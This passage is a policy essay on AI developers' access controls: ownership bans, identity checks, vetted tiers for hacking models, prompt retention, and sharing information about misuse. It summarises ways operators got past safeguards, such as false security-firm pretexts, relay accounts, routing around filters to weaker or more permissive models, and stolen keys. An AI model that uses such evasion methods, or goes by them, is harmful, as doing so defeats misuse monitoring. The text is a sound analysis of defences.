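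In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership, excluding any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever the company operates. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), Anthropic said some groups had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder reported Anthropic's argument that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies. The rule is a reasonable precaution, but it is not evidence that any particular company has helped a state.

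Anthropic's ownership test is simpler than the Commerce Department's suspended Affiliates Rule because it doesn't depend on a list. It excludes a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba without anyone having to name it. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned would meet the Commerce Department's 50% threshold if its Chinese owner were listed, but not Anthropic's majority test. Anthropic could still refuse the venture, since its rule is aimed at control from unsupported regions.

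The ownership rule stops subsidiaries whose parents appear in public records. It does much less against a shell company that does not disclose its parent, like the one Anthropic links to MiniMax, and nothing about an independent firm in a permitted country that works for a foreign ministry. Anthropic banned LKM, the French advertising agency behind the fake newsrooms, for what it did with Claude, not for its ownership.

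### Identity checks

Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that individuals must show a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images.

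Anthropic's list of required information does not include the organisation's owners. Anthropic can look up a registration number where company registers are public, but a register may show only a nominee or another shell company. A bank would ask who owns at least 25% of the company. Unless Anthropic makes further inquiries that it doesn't describe, its checks are too weak to enforce its ownership rule against a company that lies.

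Identity checks should work better against relays, which need many accounts. The checks add less to a relay's cost per request when each account carries more requests. Moonshot's network sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 56 each. Zhipu ran about 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 2,800 each. At a hypothetical price of $20 per verified identity, checking every account would add about 36 cents to each of Moonshot's requests but less than one cent to each of Zhipu's. However, an account that handles thousands of requests is easier to notice.

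Criminals already attack identity checks in other industries. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated used automation to get through parts of the checks at financial exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks and then took over their verified sessions. If a state bought accounts from such a group, each account would be tied to the documents of a real person, who might not know.

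### Vetted access to hacking models

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model at the time, to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was offering its own cyber tools to a wider group of verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since widened access and now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards reduce performance only slightly on that kind of work.

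Both companies now give customers access by tier. The requirements below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, the security work and basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of real testing work, such as an accreditation or certified staff |
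| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems such as power grids; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, risk and intended defensive use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same factors, for more advanced testing; its newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

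GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm, but that claim alone is not enough for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and produce a recent contract, test report or client reference. An invented firm would struggle to meet these requirements. A genuine security firm in a permitted country that also hacks for a government might still meet them, because its clients and certificates would be real.

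Vetting users of special hacking models also leaves ordinary models open to use under false pretexts. GTG-1002 needed only Claude Code and a plausible explanation.

OpenAI forbids customers to resell this access, pass on other people's requests or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, and does not yet accept products that let the client's staff prompt the model freely. Acting as a relay would break both companies' terms, and an approved company that did so secretly would risk losing its approval.

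Approved customers' accounts are therefore worth stealing. Anthropic says a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It never got the model, but it stole keys that Anthropic's customers used to access Claude. Anthropic now requires members of its verification programme to replace such keys at least every seven days. Criminals once had access through a stolen key for three weeks, which the new limit would have cut by about two-thirds.

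### Prompts that nobody keeps

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. They have good reasons for wanting this, such as medical confidentiality or trade secrets. The virus-research platform used such an agreement to hide its users' requests. Safety filters still check requests made under these agreements as they arrive, but investigators cannot read them later.

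Anthropic's *Covered Models* says some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests, so retaining requests helps detect them. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days, including when customers reached them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Businesses objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described the later change as a reversal and reported that OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts.

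Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default, but eligible customers can temporarily use Fable without retention for their own internal work. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. This should satisfy a hospital or a bank. But a front company that qualified for it would hold the records an investigator needed, so Anthropic would depend heavily on automated monitoring to flag misuse.

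The retention rule also does not cover Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the models that state-linked users are known to have misused most. Customers using those models keep their existing settings, except for members of the verification programme, who must accept retention unless Anthropic has already exempted them.

Cloud platforms add another company between the developer and the user. Anthropic tries to apply its rules even when people reach its models through other companies. Customers who want verified access through Google Cloud, for example, must agree to share data with Anthropic. Its commercial terms also apply its country limits to a business customer's own users. An authorised routing service or app company could therefore lose its contract if it lets in excluded users. But Anthropic may not know who those users are unless the intermediary tells it or their requests reveal it.

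### What bans achieved

Anthropic describes the operations in its September report as disrupted. For the weapons cases, it says this meant banning every account it could link to the operators, "which shut down the whole operation". The details support a more limited claim. A group in northern Yemen had used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets, and by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude. The group lost Claude's engineering help but kept the software, as happened with Mali's surveillance platform.

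Bans were probably most effective where an operation was at an early stage or needed Claude every day. S2T's project was still a pilot, and LKM's network had not built an audience. Anthropic has not reported either operator returning, but this is only weak evidence that they stopped, because they could have returned undetected.

Some operators besides Alibaba and the virus-research platform also routinely replaced their accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh, who produced fake news supporting an opposition party, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detection around the pattern of work instead of the account details. It also now tries to identify the organisation behind relay accounts before acting, so that it can ban them together.

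Limits on what a model will do sometimes worked even when users evaded access bans. Over several weeks, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used Claude through a disguised connection. Safety filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The filters blocked the work before Anthropic had identified the researcher.

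A user blocked by one company's filter can go to another company, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable proved too well guarded. The virus-research platform's developers set up an automatic test to make sure sensitive requests went to a more permissive model instead of Claude. Protection against a determined user is therefore only as strong as the weakest safeguards among the models capable of the task, including open-weight models.

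### Sharing findings with rivals and governments

AI companies can make it harder for users to switch providers by warning each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan influence account. Anthropic told other AI companies about the Chinese dating-app studio, which had used their models to make images and suggest replies. It also gave Apple and Google details of the studio's app-store accounts.

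Such warnings help most when the same person or company reappears, but they do not make a permissive filter stricter. Sharing them can also harm anyone wrongly accused. BBS, the Turkish company, denies involvement in the Malaysian operation. If every developer refused a firm because of one competitor's unpublished logs, the firm could lose access to all the leading models without seeing the evidence. Developers should share technical indicators and their level of confidence, and each should make its own decision.

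Anthropic decides which governments to share information with and what to tell them. It says it passes intelligence to authorities where appropriate, but Malaysia's regulator was still waiting for a reply in late November. Anthropic may have had legal reasons for not answering, or doubts about giving users' data to a body that the operators had hoped to sell to. Even so, a government's chance of learning who targeted its voters should not depend on a foreign company's unexplained choice.

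### Whether companies should have to publish

Martin reported that David Agranovich was partly concerned about press coverage when he warned that companies will stop publishing their findings unless somebody rewards them for publishing or requires them to publish. He expected some headlines to say that Claude was used for harm without mentioning that Anthropic found and stopped the misuse.

AI companies have an incentive not to investigate misuse, because publishing the results brings bad headlines and a company that never looks has nothing to report. Voluntary publication also makes it hard to compare developers, because each chooses which cases to publish.

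Requiring AI companies to publish everything they find could lead them to investigate less, to avoid embarrassment. Full publication could also warn suspects, expose victims or name people on weak evidence. Anthropic named the company where one of the Hunan operators had interned and another where the operator had sought a job, though it alleged no wrongdoing by either.

A better rule would separate reporting from publication. Developers above a certain size would have to monitor for state-linked misuse and report serious cases confidentially to an authority, much as banks report suspicious payments. Each year they would also publish how many accounts they banned for each kind of misuse, how confident they were, and how many operators they saw return. They would name a company only after giving it a chance to respond. The annual figures would show whether the published cases were typical,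 though they would not settle individual disputes.

The confidential part would work only if users could trust the authority. A Chinese or Iranian version of the same law could force developers to report dissidents. Even in a democracy, officials would have a strong interest in prompts from foreign ministries and journalists, so the law would need to limit what companies hand over without a court order.

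### Who pays for the restrictions

The ownership rule had little immediate commercial effect, according to Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. American AI companies already faced barriers in the Chinese market. The rule mainly hurts people at Chinese-owned companies outside China. An engineer at a German manufacturer with a Chinese parent loses access to Claude because of what Chinese law might one day require of the parent. A dishonest subsidiary will hide its owner to avoid the refusal an honest one would receive.

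The ownership rule still has some use because it forces an excluded company to hide its ownership to get access, which costs money and gives Anthropic a clear reason to ban the company once it finds out. The case for excluding an openly Chinese-owned firm is much weaker for routine office work than for hacking models. Anthropic could vary its ownership limits by capability, as it does with its verification tiers, though its complaints about copying also involve generally available models.

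Identity checks could drive away users who are at risk from their own governments. Some people in Iran or China use false locations to get around censorship, and they could give up the service if asked for a passport. TechRadar reported that ordinary users were already worried about how their documents would be stored. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data and will disclose it only when legally required.

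Independent security researchers can get only the lowest tier of either company's programme. New testing firms may lack the year of registration or the client references that Anthropic wants. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but says that high demand is causing delays and that approved users may still meet refusals. Professional security researchers therefore face more obstacles than a state agency that can run an open-weight model without approval.

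### When the customer is the company's own government

Anthropic bans Chinese security bureaus from using Claude but has sold it to the Pentagon on terms that allow offensive hacking. Defensible reasons for treating them differently include American courts and a free press. But these access rules are designed to stop foreign states from using fronts, and they do little to check the developer's own government. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access. If an American agency sought that access through a contractor without disclosing its role, the government would be helping to vet its own front. There is no evidence that this has happened.

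The voluntary framework that President Trump called for in June 2026 does not fill this gap. Officials could use up to 30 days' access before a release to test whether a model can find serious software flaws, or whether a false cover story gets past its safeguards. They would learn nothing about the model's future customers, because a front company can open an account after the release. Developers can also, in principle, decline to take part.

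In practice the US government has more power than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it can influence which customers get a model as well as when the developer releases it. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. When they ended, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations, following the US government's approval". Before the withdrawal, Anthropic had been extending its programme for defenders to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

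The government also has its own interest in the models it tests. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos with help from Anthropic's engineers, so officials could use early access to learn how useful a model would be for their own operations. The framework's details are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials who test models are separate from the agencies that use them.

Courts, congressional committees and whistleblowers provide some oversight, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Developers could publish the general terms they give government customers, any exceptions to their usual bans, and whether they can see those customers' prompts. The California lawsuit has already made much of this information public for Anthropic and the Pentagon, without revealing what any officer typed into Claude.
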